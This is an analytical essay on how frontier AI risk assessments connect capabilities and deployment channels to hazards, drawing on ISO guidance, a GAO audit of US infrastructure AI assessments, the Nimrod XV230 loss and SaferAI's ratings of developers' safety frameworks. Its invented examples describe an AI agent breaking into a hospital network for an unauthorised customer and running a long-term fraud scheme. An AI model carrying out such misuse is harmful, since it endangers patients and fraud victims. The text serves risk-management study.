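# Completeness in frontier AI risk assessments: connecting capabilities and deployment channels to hazards

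## What a complete risk assessment has to connect

A frontier AI risk assessment is a developer's account of how its most capable models could cause serious harm, how likely that harm is, and what the developer does to prevent it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines frontier systems as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under this definition, a model can stop being a frontier system when more capable models are released.

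Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and other developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they identify, assess and reduce severe risks from their most capable models. Typically, a company tests a new model for a few dangerous abilities and adds safeguards if the results pass a stated level.

An assessment can begin with two lists, one of what the model can do and one of the channels through which it acts or people use it, such as a chat website or a programming interface (API) that lets other companies build on the model. A developer can complete both lists without identifying any way someone could get hurt. Connecting these capabilities and channels to harms is harder than listing them.

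### The ordinary steps of risk management

Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from two documents that were not written for AI. ISO 31000 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2018) is a guideline for any organisation and any type of risk. Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), is for people who draft safety standards for products and systems.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad and covers a missed sales target as well as an explosion. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm, where harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take their sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but prefer Guide 51 for content, because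 the aim is to protect people. Under Guide 51's definition, describing a risk requires judging both how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

The sequence runs as follows.

1. Scope. The developer states what it will assess, what it leaves out, and how much risk it will accept.
2. Identification. It looks for the sources of risk, the events they could lead to and the consequences.
3. Analysis. It estimates how likely each harm is and how severe.
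4. Evaluation. It compares the estimate with the level it said it would accept.
5. Mitigation. It reduces the risk until the level is acceptable, or it doesn't go ahead.

In practice, as ISO points out, people repeat this loop many times. For example, a safeguard can create a new risk, and the developer then returns to the identification step.

Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, an assessor first identifies the likely users, then the intended use and the misuse a supplier could reasonably foresee, and then each hazard that arises in those uses. The assessor estimates the risk from each hazard only after these steps. A list of capabilities and deployment channels roughly covers the steps before hazard identification, so the assessor still has to use it to identify the hazards.

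### Risk sources, hazards and scenarios

Seven terms do most of the work in connecting a model to a harm.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Anything about a model or its setting that can give rise to risk | No clear rule on who may switch an agent off |
| Capability | Something a model is able to do when well prompted and equipped | Finding exploitable flaws in a large body of code |
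| Propensity | What a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do | Stating invented facts with confidence |
| Affordance | What the setting lets a model do | Running commands that no person approves one by one |
| Deployment surface | A channel through which a model acts or is used | An agent with a browser and a command line |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm, stated specifically enough to assess | An agent that will break into a hospital network for a customer with no right to test it |
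| Risk scenario | A step-by-step account of how a risk source on a given surface leads to a given harm | An attacker poses as a security tester, the agent gets into the hospital's network, the attacker locks the records, and emergency care stops |

Risk source is the widest term. ISO defines it as an element that "alone or in combination" can give rise to risk. Capabilities, propensities and affordances are all risk sources, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also groups them this way. Ziosi and colleagues treat hazards as a special class of risk source with an inherent harmful property, such as high voltage or a pathogen. AI risk sources are rarely so clearly harmful in themselves. "Cyber" is a topic, and "can find software flaws" is a capability that defenders want as much as attackers do. To identify a hazard, an assessment has to specify who could use the capability,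 through which surface and against what.

AI safety writers also use "threat model" for much the same thing. Feakins and colleagues match the term to Guide 51's "hazardous event," an event that can cause harm.

Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' frameworks concentrate on capabilities and some propensities, such as undermining safeguards, and give less systematic attention to affordances and the context of deployment. This seems to me a mistake, since affordances often determine whether a model can act on its capabilities. A model that can only describe a break-in may be able to carry one out once it has network access.

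### Three meanings of "complete"

Calling an assessment "complete" can mean that its inventory lists every capability and every surface. It can also mean that every item has a recorded disposition, either a link to an assessed hazard or an exclusion with a stated reason. Or it can mean that the assessors traced every serious harm they could think of back to all the sources that could produce it.

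A full inventory does not guarantee full dispositions or full tracing, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a developer has a model with four notable capabilities and offers or runs it on five surfaces. It does not release the model's weights, and it records that exclusion when it sets the scope. Each capability can appear on each surface, so there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The developer's inventory is complete, and its table looks like this.

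| | Chat product | API | Agent with tools | Internal use | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | no entry | linked | linked | no entry | no entry |
| Persuasive writing | linked | no entry | no entry | no entry | excluded |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | linked | linked | no entry | no entry | excluded |
| Long computer tasks | no entry | no entry | no entry | no entry | no entry |

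Of the 20 pairs of capability and deployment channel, five link to a hazard and two have an exclusion, so coverage, the share of pairs with a disposition, is 35%. For the other 13, a reader can't tell whether somebody checked and found nothing to worry about or nobody checked. These gaps include every pair involving internal use and every pair involving the ability to carry out long tasks on a computer, perhaps because that ability does no harm by itself.

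The 35% is the share of pairs that have a disposition, and those seven pairs might account for nearly all of the risk or very little of it. A developer could also quickly reach 100% by entering "low risk" for the other thirteen pairs without analyzing them. The percentage is therefore useful mainly when it is low, and the quality of each entry has to be checked separately.

### Following one pair to a harm

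One example pairs a capability, finding software flaws, with a deployment channel, an agent with tools. The agent can open network connections and run commands without a person approving each one. The hazard, as given in the table of terms, is that a customer with no right to test a hospital group's network tells the agent to break in.

For the likelihood, ISO/IEC makes the probability of harm depend on exposure to the hazard, on whether a hazardous event occurs, and on the possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose the developer expects ten such attempts a year. Each has a 2% chance of getting in. Once an attacker is in, there is a 5% chance that the hospital's staff fail to contain the intrusion before emergency systems go down. If each chance is conditional on the step before it, the developer can multiply:

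10 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.01 events a year, or one in a century.

For the severity, suppose the region loses its emergency systems for a week and about 150 people die. The developer said when it set the scope that it would accept an event that kills more than 100 people at most once in 1,000 years. The risk is ten times that limit.

The safeguard requires customers to prove that they control a network before the agent will probe it. If this cuts the chance of a break-in from 2% to 0.1%, the likelihood falls to 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years, and the remaining risk is within the limit.

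Every figure here is invented, and real ones would be hard to get. The estimate of the safeguard's effect is probably the least reliable. ISO warns that controls may not have the effect their designers assumed, and Ziosi and colleagues say evidence on how well controls work for frontier AI is severely limited. If the check only halved the chance of a break-in, the risk would still be five times over the limit. But critics can now ask where the 0.1% came from, which they couldn't do if the assessment had only an empty cell or the word "cyber".

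Traceability means that a reader can follow each inventory item to its hazards, and each hazard back to its sources, evidence and safeguards. It depends on routine record-keeping. Ziosi and colleagues want the risk register, the document that lists the identified risks, to include the scope and assumptions, the methods used to identify risks, and a history of changes. Feakins and colleagues describe the hazard logs that safety engineers keep, which an organisation can link to a tracking system that assigns an action to each unacceptable hazard.

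An exclusion needs the same care. In the example, the developer excludes laboratory troubleshooting in the test environment because the test machine has no connection to the outside or to laboratory equipment, and only two biosecurity specialists read the output. The developer concludes that the advice has no route to anyone who would misuse it, and adds that the exclusion lapses if anyone connects the machine to a network. A reviewer can check this reasoning, which would not be possible if the developer had written only "low risk". If the check finds that the machine does have a connection, the exclusion fails.

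### Why enumeration runs out

Even if the developer honestly fills in the 13 empty cells, so that every item has a disposition, the assessment can still miss a serious harm because each cell covers one capability in isolation.

Four capabilities make six pairs (4 × 3 / 2). Each pair can occur on each of the five surfaces, which adds 30 cells to the original 20. If the developer had stopped at its seven dispositions, it would have covered 7 / 50, or 14%, of the larger table. Ten capabilities would make 45 pairs and a table of 50 + 225 = 275 cells. Counting every combination of the ten, not just pairs, gives 1,023 combinations and 5,115 cells, even without propensities, affordances or types of user. Nobody will assess that many cells carefully, and most of them would be meaningless.

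One of the 30 new cells does matter because it combines persuasive writing with the ability to carry out long computer tasks. With both capabilities, an agent with tools could go beyond writing a convincing message or filling in forms and run a confidence trick for weeks, winning a victim's trust, keeping up false accounts on several platforms, and moving the money at the end.

In forward tracing, assessors start from the inventory and ask what each item could lead to. They would eventually reach this cell, as one of 50. Backward tracing gets there faster. Assessors start from a harm, such as thousands of people losing their savings to fraud, and ask what would have to be true for it to happen. They then identify the steps involved, the capabilities those steps require, and the surfaces where those capabilities are available together.

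Meta did something like this in its 2025 framework. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) presents the framework's cyber section in three columns: an outcome, a threat scenario and the capabilities that enable it. One outcome is widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams. In the scenario, a scam is automated from end to end, from grooming victims to moving funds, at far less than the black-market price. The enabling capabilities are web and tool automation together with long-term planning and execution. Persuasion is not listed among them, though the scenario begins with grooming. Meta may have taken fluent writing for granted, but the omission suggests that tracing backward from outcomes to capabilities needs checking too.

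One common technique is the fishbone diagram, in which analysts put an event at the head of a fish and draw its possible causes as the bones. Ziosi and colleagues report earlier work that found the technique useful for frontier AI under high uncertainty but poorly suited to risks with non-linear interactions, such as competition between developers. The same work recommended using published taxonomies of AI risk to reduce blind spots, but cautioned that without empirical data a taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness. A long list of capabilities can mislead in the same way.

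Developers also differ on which harms count as serious. Under OpenAI's framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Jackson and colleagues report that xAI's 2025 framework set the threshold for catastrophic misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. A terrorist attack that killed 150 people at the hypothetical hospital group would meet xAI's definition but not OpenAI's. Two developers could therefore each trace back every harm they call serious and still cover quite different sets of harms. Feakins and colleagues raise a similar question about goal misspecification, where developers train a model towards the wrong objective. They ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches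 billions of dollars, and who decides.

Neither direction is enough alone. Working backward from harms finds the combinations of capability and deployment channel that matter without checking thousands of them, but only for harms somebody has already imagined. Working forward from the combinations is slow and mostly finds nothing, but an unusual one can lead assessors to ask about a harm nobody had listed. Engineers have formal methods for both kinds of search, although they designed many of them for systems that behave more predictably than language models.

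### Capability thresholds

Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards, but do not state how much risk the developer will accept. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber, in the 2025 version that Jackson and colleagues quote, applies when a model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Magic, a smaller developer, set one of its thresholds at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of discovering new vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure.

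*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which are based on the likelihood and severity of harm, and compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used in training. Older industries use risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, and the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Frontier AI has few comparable figures, and they say its thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk.

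The hospital example shows what the proxy leaves out. Suppose the same model is deployed in the chat product, where a person has to carry out every step, and the chance of a break-in drops from 2% to 0.2%. The risk drops tenfold, to one event in 1,000 years, but the model's capability is unchanged, so it falls on the same side of the threshold in both deployments. The risk also changes if hospitals fix their software or more criminals take an interest, while the capability result stays the same. As Jackson and colleagues put it, one capability may pose manageable risks in one context and intolerable risks in another.

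There is still a fair case for using capability as a proxy for risk. A developer can test a capability before release, but it has no accident record from which to calculate the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts capability thresholds as a possible trigger for extra safety measures. The proxy is defensible if someone has written down how the capability would lead to the harm, because readers can then judge whether the threshold is set at a sensible level.

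OpenAI partly connects capabilities to harm. Its framework commits it to maintain a threat model that identifies specific risks of severe harm for each category of capability it tracks, and to set thresholds accordingly. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds no explicit link between those thresholds and the company's definition of severe harm. A reader who knows that a model has crossed the "High" threshold still doesn't know how likely OpenAI thinks it is to cause thousands of deaths.

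Jackson and colleagues also find problems with how thresholds are defined. Because thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs, a model just under the line counts as safe. Words such as "meaningful" and "significant" leave room for argument about where the line is. It is often unclear whether a threshold refers to what the model can do alone or what an expert can do with it. A few developers have tried numerical thresholds. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

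They propose modelling the path with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity with its own probabilities and arrows show which quantities influence others. New evidence about one node then updates the probabilities of the rest. In the hospital example, a capability test would inform the 2% chance of a break-in. The estimate of ten attempts a year would have to come from data on attackers, and the 5% from what is known about hospital defences.

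## Two inventories that were not tied to risk: US infrastructure AI and the Nimrod aircraft

The hospital example needed three estimates to get from a capability to a likelihood. The two groups in this section both began by making long lists. In January 2024, nine US government agencies submitted AI risk assessments for the country's critical infrastructure with almost no estimates of likelihood. About twenty years earlier, a team assessing the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, estimated likelihoods but got an important one badly wrong.

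### Seventeen assessments of AI in US infrastructure

The US government divides critical infrastructure, such as water, electricity and hospitals, into 16 sectors and gives each at least one lead agency. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 required the lead agencies to assess how the use of AI could endanger their sectors. They had to report to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) within 90 days and every year after that. The agencies delivered 17 assessments, one for each sector and another for election infrastructure.

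The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed all 17 in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its auditors drew six activities from federal guidance and checked the list with experts, including some at DHS. They counted an activity as fully addressed if an assessment included every element, and as partly addressed if it included at least one but not all.

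| Activity | Result across the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Documenting the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identifying uses of AI in the sector | 17 fully |
| Identifying the potential risks of those uses | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluating the level of risk | None fully |
| Identifying mitigation strategies | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Mapping mitigation strategies to risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

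The agencies listed more than 150 beneficial uses of AI in their assessments, by DHS's count. They also proposed many safeguards, including testing, backup systems, kill switches and checks on the data that feed a model.

To identify a risk fully, an agency had to give the threat, the vulnerability, the level of impact and the likelihood. GAO defines likelihood as the probability that a threat can exploit a given vulnerability, which is roughly the 2% in the hospital example. Only one assessment included a likelihood, and it must have lacked something else, since no agency got full marks for the activity.

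For the level of risk, GAO checked whether each of the 17 assessments measured both the probability of an event and the magnitude of the harm, and none did. By Guide 51's definition, the agencies had described possible harms but not yet a risk.

No agency fully mapped its safeguards to risks, either. One agency discussed the risks of using AI to run communications networks and wrote that there were multiple strategies for keeping the networks reliable, but didn't name any. Another listed safeguards against attackers who use AI but didn't connect them to the particular risks it had specified. The mapping matters because different risks can need different safeguards. A kill switch may help when somebody has tampered with a water company's AI system, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from using a different AI system to write convincing emails to the company's staff.

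GAO's scores measure whether an element was present and give little indication of how good it was. An assessment could get full marks for mitigation by listing strategies, whether or not they would work. GAO also withheld the names of the sectors because the information could be sensitive, so outsiders can't compare a particular assessment with what later happened in its sector.

### The template and the deadline

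The agencies told GAO that finishing the work in 90 days was a significant challenge. Most added that uses of AI were changing fast and that their sectors had little data on uses or risks. Officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinated the work, said they had concentrated on finding use cases and information about their risks.

DHS's instructions probably caused more of the gaps than the deadline did. Most agencies followed a template and guidance that DHS had issued in late 2023, which left out the likelihood of a risk, the level of risk, and the mapping of safeguards to risks. No agency fully addressed any of the three activities that include these. At least 15 of the 17 assessments fully addressed the other three activities. If lack of time had been the main problem, one would expect more gaps in the methods and the lists of safeguards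 too. This doesn't prove that the instructions were the cause, since the omitted activities are also the hardest and a rushed agency would drop them first.

An agency can say that one event is more likely than another without giving percentages, and even a rough ranking would have helped it decide which uses to protect first. Leaving a likelihood blank when nobody has the data has some merit, because a made-up percentage can be mistaken for knowledge.

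CISA issued a new template in August 2024 that provides for percentages or rankings. GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. Agencies using the template also map safeguards to specific uses of AI. This is looser than mapping them to risks, because a single use can go wrong in several ways. A DHS framework published that November covered the level of impact but not the likelihood.

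GAO recommended in December 2024 that DHS quickly close the remaining gaps and share the result with all the lead agencies. DHS agreed and set 31 March 2025 as the date for new guidance, but missed it. GAO lists the recommendation as open. In February 2026, DHS explained that an executive order of March 2025 had led the government to pause work on National Security Memorandum 22, a 2024 policy on infrastructure security, while reviewing it. DHS did not expect final guidance from that review before June 2026. It now estimates that it will meet the recommendation by 31 March 2027, more than three years after the agencies submitted their first assessments.

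### Where the agencies' chain broke

The agencies completed most of risk identification but moved on to mitigation without completing risk analysis. As a result, they had a list of AI uses and a list of safeguards, but no estimate of the risk.

DHS was best placed to notice the problem, since it wrote the template and could have compared it with existing federal guidance on risk assessment before sending it out. CISA had a second chance when it analysed the completed assessments together for safety guidelines that DHS published in April 2024. It identified patterns in how the sectors were adopting AI, and checking the 17 assessments for likelihoods would have revealed the problem. CISA improved the template that summer, but GAO's audit had been running since February, so it is hard to tell how much CISA would have changed without the audit.

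People outside government might also have helped. Each sector has one or more councils of owners and operators, and 17 of the 18 councils told GAO that their agency had asked them for input on AI risks. Council members run the power plants and water systems, and some presumably know how often attackers try to break into them.

The comparison with frontier AI is limited because a lead agency doesn't build the AI systems its sector buys. A frontier developer can test its own model, watch how customers use it through an API, and delay a release, so it has less excuse for lacking evidence about capability. It may be less able than the agencies to make the other estimates, because it doesn't run the hospital or power plant and may never hear about an attack there.

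The agencies also started closer to a hazard than a developer does. A use such as "using AI to run a communications network" already includes a setting and an operator, while a capability such as "can complete long computer tasks" includes neither. A general-purpose model also has far more possible uses than any sector could list. If the agencies began with specific uses and still failed to determine a level of risk in 17 assessments, a developer that begins with capabilities shouldn't expect to determine one without deliberate work.

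The template's influence is probably the lesson that applies best to frontier AI. Staff who must complete an assessment before a launch will tend to fill in the fields they are given. If the form has columns for capability, channel and safeguard but none for the harm or its likelihood, most of them will submit a form that looks complete but omits both.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod case shows that including a likelihood field in a form does not ensure that an inventory is tied to risk. On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod XV230 took on fuel from a tanker aircraft over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. According to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, the crew's last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning. The aircraft then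 exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He thought fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling. The Military Aviation Authority, which now regulates British military flying, describes in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* how such fuel could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through joints and seals. The fuel reached a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, where a duct carried very hot air from the engines. The engineering journal JPT notes that the duct ran through the bottom of the bay, where fuel could pool. In a speech on safety cases, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the crew had no chance of controlling the fire, because that part of the aircraft was out of their reach and had no automatic fire suppression.

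*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the review's executive summary, describes how engineers created the danger in three stages over about twenty years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a cooling pack fed by hot air in about 1979, and permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. The cooling pack kept the duct hot for much of the flight, and refuelling in the air made an overflow possible. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the valve and the duct both worked as designed on the day of the accident, and the crew flew the aircraft correctly. An engineer who tested the valve and the duct separately could have passed both. Persuasive writing and long computer tasks were a similar combination in the invented inventory, where neither entry looked like fraud by itself.

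### The hazard log

From September 2002, regulations required British military aircraft to have a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Some AI developers and researchers now propose safety cases for frontier models. The Nimrod's safety case cost £400,000. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, and the Nimrod project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) did the third, finishing in 2005. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

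Engineers keep the material for a safety case in a hazard log, a register of every hazard they have found, what they know about it, and what they have done about it. Under the MOD's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, a procedure for defence projects, staff update the log when they find a new hazard or when the design, a procedure or the operating environment changes. They mark a hazard that no longer applies as closed instead of deleting it, so that later readers can see it was there. An earlier version, *SMP11* (2007), calls for starting the log at the earliest stage of a programme and keeping it "live" from then on.

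An entry in the log therefore shows only that somebody found a hazard. Haddon-Cave found that when BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards "open", meaning they still needed work, and 30% "unclassified", meaning they had no risk category. The two groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together, but at least 40% of the entries were unfinished, and possibly many more.

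Hazard H73, which was in both groups, covered the fire risk from the hot duct. The Nimrod engineers had therefore listed the place where the fire on XV230 began.

### What became of Hazard H73

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. Many of these hazards carried only a vague recommendation for further work. The project team didn't read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without reading any of them.

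The project team then classified H73, one of the unfinished hazards, as "Tolerable". George Baber, the air commodore who had led the team, later told the inquest that it had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", Army Technology reported. When a rating combines likelihood with severity, a low enough likelihood can make even the loss of an aircraft look acceptable, which seems to be what happened with H73.

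The Military Aviation Authority's manual sets out several statements in the safety case that should have supported such a judgement and were false.

| Subject | According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection in the affected zone | A detection and suppression system | No such system there |
| Use of the hot duct | Only while starting engines | Routinely throughout the flight |
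| Insulation | Kept the surface cooler than the air inside | Gaps, bare sections and patches in poor condition |
| Leaks from fuel couplings | Once in a million flying hours | About one a fortnight across the operational aircraft by 2006 |

One leak a fortnight is 26 a year. If the safety case's figure covered all the couplings on an aircraft, the Nimrods would have had to fly 26 million hours a year to produce that many leaks, which would take about 3,000 aircraft flying continuously. If the figure was for a single coupling, the gap between the predicted and actual leak rates is smaller, because an aircraft has many couplings. The Military Aviation Authority still judges the figure far too optimistic given the service record.

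The error about the fire suppression system was arguably worse, because readers who believe the bay has a way to put out fires have little reason to look further at what might start one. They can still question a leak rate that is wrong by a factor of ten.

The assessors also missed the overflow as a source of fuel, although service experience had already shown that fuel could spill during refuelling and that it could get back into the fuselage. Haddon-Cave thought that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230, and he is probably right, even though the assessors had missed this source. If they had finished the work on H73 and asked what would happen if fuel reached the duct, they could have protected the bay without knowing where the fuel would come from. Working backward from a fire in the bay would also have given them a reason to ask which parts of the aircraft could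 put fuel there.

### Who could have seen it

The Nimrod assessment failed between identifying hazards and analysing them, at nearly the same step as the agencies' assessments. The project team then filled the gap by giving H73 a rating that nobody had properly worked out, even though the aircraft was in service. This was close to writing "low risk" in an empty cell of the invented inventory.

The unfinished work would have been easy to notice. BAE Systems knew what it had left undone, the project team could have counted the open entries in the reports it had paid for, and QinetiQ's job was to check those reports. Air and ground crews could have corrected the factual errors, since air crews would have known that the duct was in use throughout a flight and ground crews knew about the leaks. But operators at RAF Kinloss, one of the Nimrod's home bases, weren't aware that the original safety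 case existed, and the only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

Another warning came in November 2004, when a duct of the same kind ruptured on a different Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave said it should have been a "wake up call". He attributed much of the inattention to a belief among those involved that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He also blamed cuts and reorganisation at the MOD, where finance had taken priority over airworthiness.

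Army Technology reported that Baber told the inquest that mistakes in the hazard assessment meant the team missed a chance to find the fault, and that he called placing fuel couplings beside a hot pipe a "fundamental design flaw". BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised, in a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The MOD accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, which Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed in *Nimrod Review*, a statement that December. The changes included a new approach to safety cases. Haddon-Cave had wanted to rename them "risk cases" because many were written to show that an aircraft was safe, without enough thought about how it might be unsafe.

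The manual also includes a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that it is easy to claim engineers have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and then cite the hazard log as evidence. The Nimrod's log could have supported that claim because it marked H73 as "Tolerable".

### How far the Nimrod carries over to frontier models

An aircraft is in most ways easier to assess than a frontier AI model. Engineers understand how fuel ignites on a hot surface, they can check whether a bay has a fire extinguisher, and the Nimrod had decades of maintenance records. A frontier developer often can't explain why a model behaves as it does, and it has no comparable record of how often a given failure occurs. Readers shouldn't expect a language model's hazard log to contain failure rates, or accept them without scrutiny if it does. For the same reason, more of the serious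 hazards may be missing from the log, so completing every entry would do less for a frontier developer than it would have done for the Nimrod.

Almost the same record-keeping failures can occur at an AI developer, because they had little to do with aircraft. A developer can also record a hazard and leave it open, pass it to another team with a note about further work, and get a signature from a reviewer who hasn't read the file. It can describe its product as designed when customers use it differently, as the assessors did with the duct. It can also record a safeguard that doesn't exist, for instance by stating that a test machine has no route to the internet when nobody has tried to connect.

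Frontier AI developers have less reason to believe a system is "safe anyway" than the RAF had with the Nimrod. The RAF had 30 years of flights by the same type of aircraft, and even that record was a poor guide because the modifications of 1979 and 1989 had changed the aircraft. A frontier developer may replace its model within months, and can give the existing one a browser or a command line in a single product update. A good record from before such a change is weak evidence of the system's safety afterwards.

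## Twelve developers' safety frameworks scored on how they identify risk

The infrastructure agencies filled in a template written by DHS, but frontier developers in effect write their own when they publish safety frameworks. If a framework omits a step, the assessments that follow it can easily omit it too. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. All twelve developers had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the same promise but had not published one.

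### How SaferAI gave the scores

The researchers scored each developer's framework on 65 criteria, making 780 developer-criterion pairs. They took the criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), an earlier proposal, also largely from SaferAI, that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Each criterion has a checklist. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it covers it in some detail but with important gaps, and 100% if the treatment is exemplary, with four other scores in between. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and averaged the scores within four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Two people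 did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so a developer that disagrees can point to the exact passage.

Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would score 54%.

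The low totals partly reflect a demanding scale. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and say low scores may be natural in a field this young. Small differences in rank don't mean much. Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind here, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gives DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. It counts research and other evidence beyond the frameworks. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the technology group in the United Arab Emirates that came third.

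A more serious limitation is that the scores cover written commitments, not practice. A company with careful staff and a thin document will score too low, while one that breaks its promises will score too high. The researchers give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results. Like GAO's scores for the agencies, these scores mostly measure whether something is present, so a developer can get credit for defining a threshold that is too high to catch anything.

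Even so, a written commitment has some value, because outsiders can hold a company to it. When SaferAI published an earlier round of ratings, its chief executive told Semafor that companies initially "weren't even writing down their plans" (*AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025).

### Which risks the frameworks cover

The twelve frameworks have a median score of 16% on risk identification, with a range of 7% to 32%. A hypothetical company that adopted the best practices of all twelve developers would score 47%. Developers therefore can't reach a good score just by copying each other, because some of the work is missing from every framework.

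The table below shows these scores alongside the risks each framework covers, as listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models and helped originate the idea of such frameworks. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Risk identification | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement |
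| Anthropic | 26% | CBRN, cyber, automated AI research |
| Meta | 23% | Chemical and biological, cyber |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| xAI | 22% | Malicious use including CBRN and cyber weapons, loss of control |
| G42 | 17% | Biological, cyber |
| NVIDIA | 14% | CBRN, cyber, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale unlawful discrimination |
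| Magic | 12% | Cyber, AI research, autonomous replication, possibly biological |
| Amazon | 11% | CBRN, cyber, automated AI research |
| Cohere | 7% | Malicious use such as malware, harmful outputs such as insecure code |
| Microsoft | 7% | CBRN, cyber, advanced autonomy |
| Naver | 7% | Loss of control, misuse such as biochemical weapons |

A longer list doesn't guarantee a higher score. Meta covers two areas and comes third, largely because it describes how the harms could happen.

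By SaferAI's count, nine of the twelve developers monitor between two and four risk domains, and most don't explain why they leave out the others. OpenAI and Meta publish tests for including a risk, such as whether the harm would be severe and whether existing tools already make it possible, but they don't show how the excluded risks fail those tests. Meta doesn't address manipulation, for example, and as with an empty cell in the invented inventory, a reader can't tell why.

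Cohere explicitly excludes radiological and nuclear risks, along with the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves, because it considers the research behind them methodologically immature. Giving a reason for an exclusion is more than most of the other developers do, so Cohere's score of 10% or less for explaining its exclusions seems a little harsh. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10%. Still, Cohere's reason is weak, because immature research leaves the size of a risk uncertain and doesn't show that it is small.

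### Risks nobody has listed yet

Nine developers scored 0% for processes to find unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, may reveal new risks. NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve describes a deliberate search for new categories of risk.

OpenAI's 2023 framework set up a workstream, which it no longer has, for finding new categories of risk and admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". SaferAI gives Meta some credit under a different heading, monitoring after release, because Meta plans periodic workshops on new threats and promises to design tests for any it finds. But Meta's process for adding a risk starts only when a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, so a model that can do part of the work for a criminal may be on sale for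 months before the process starts.

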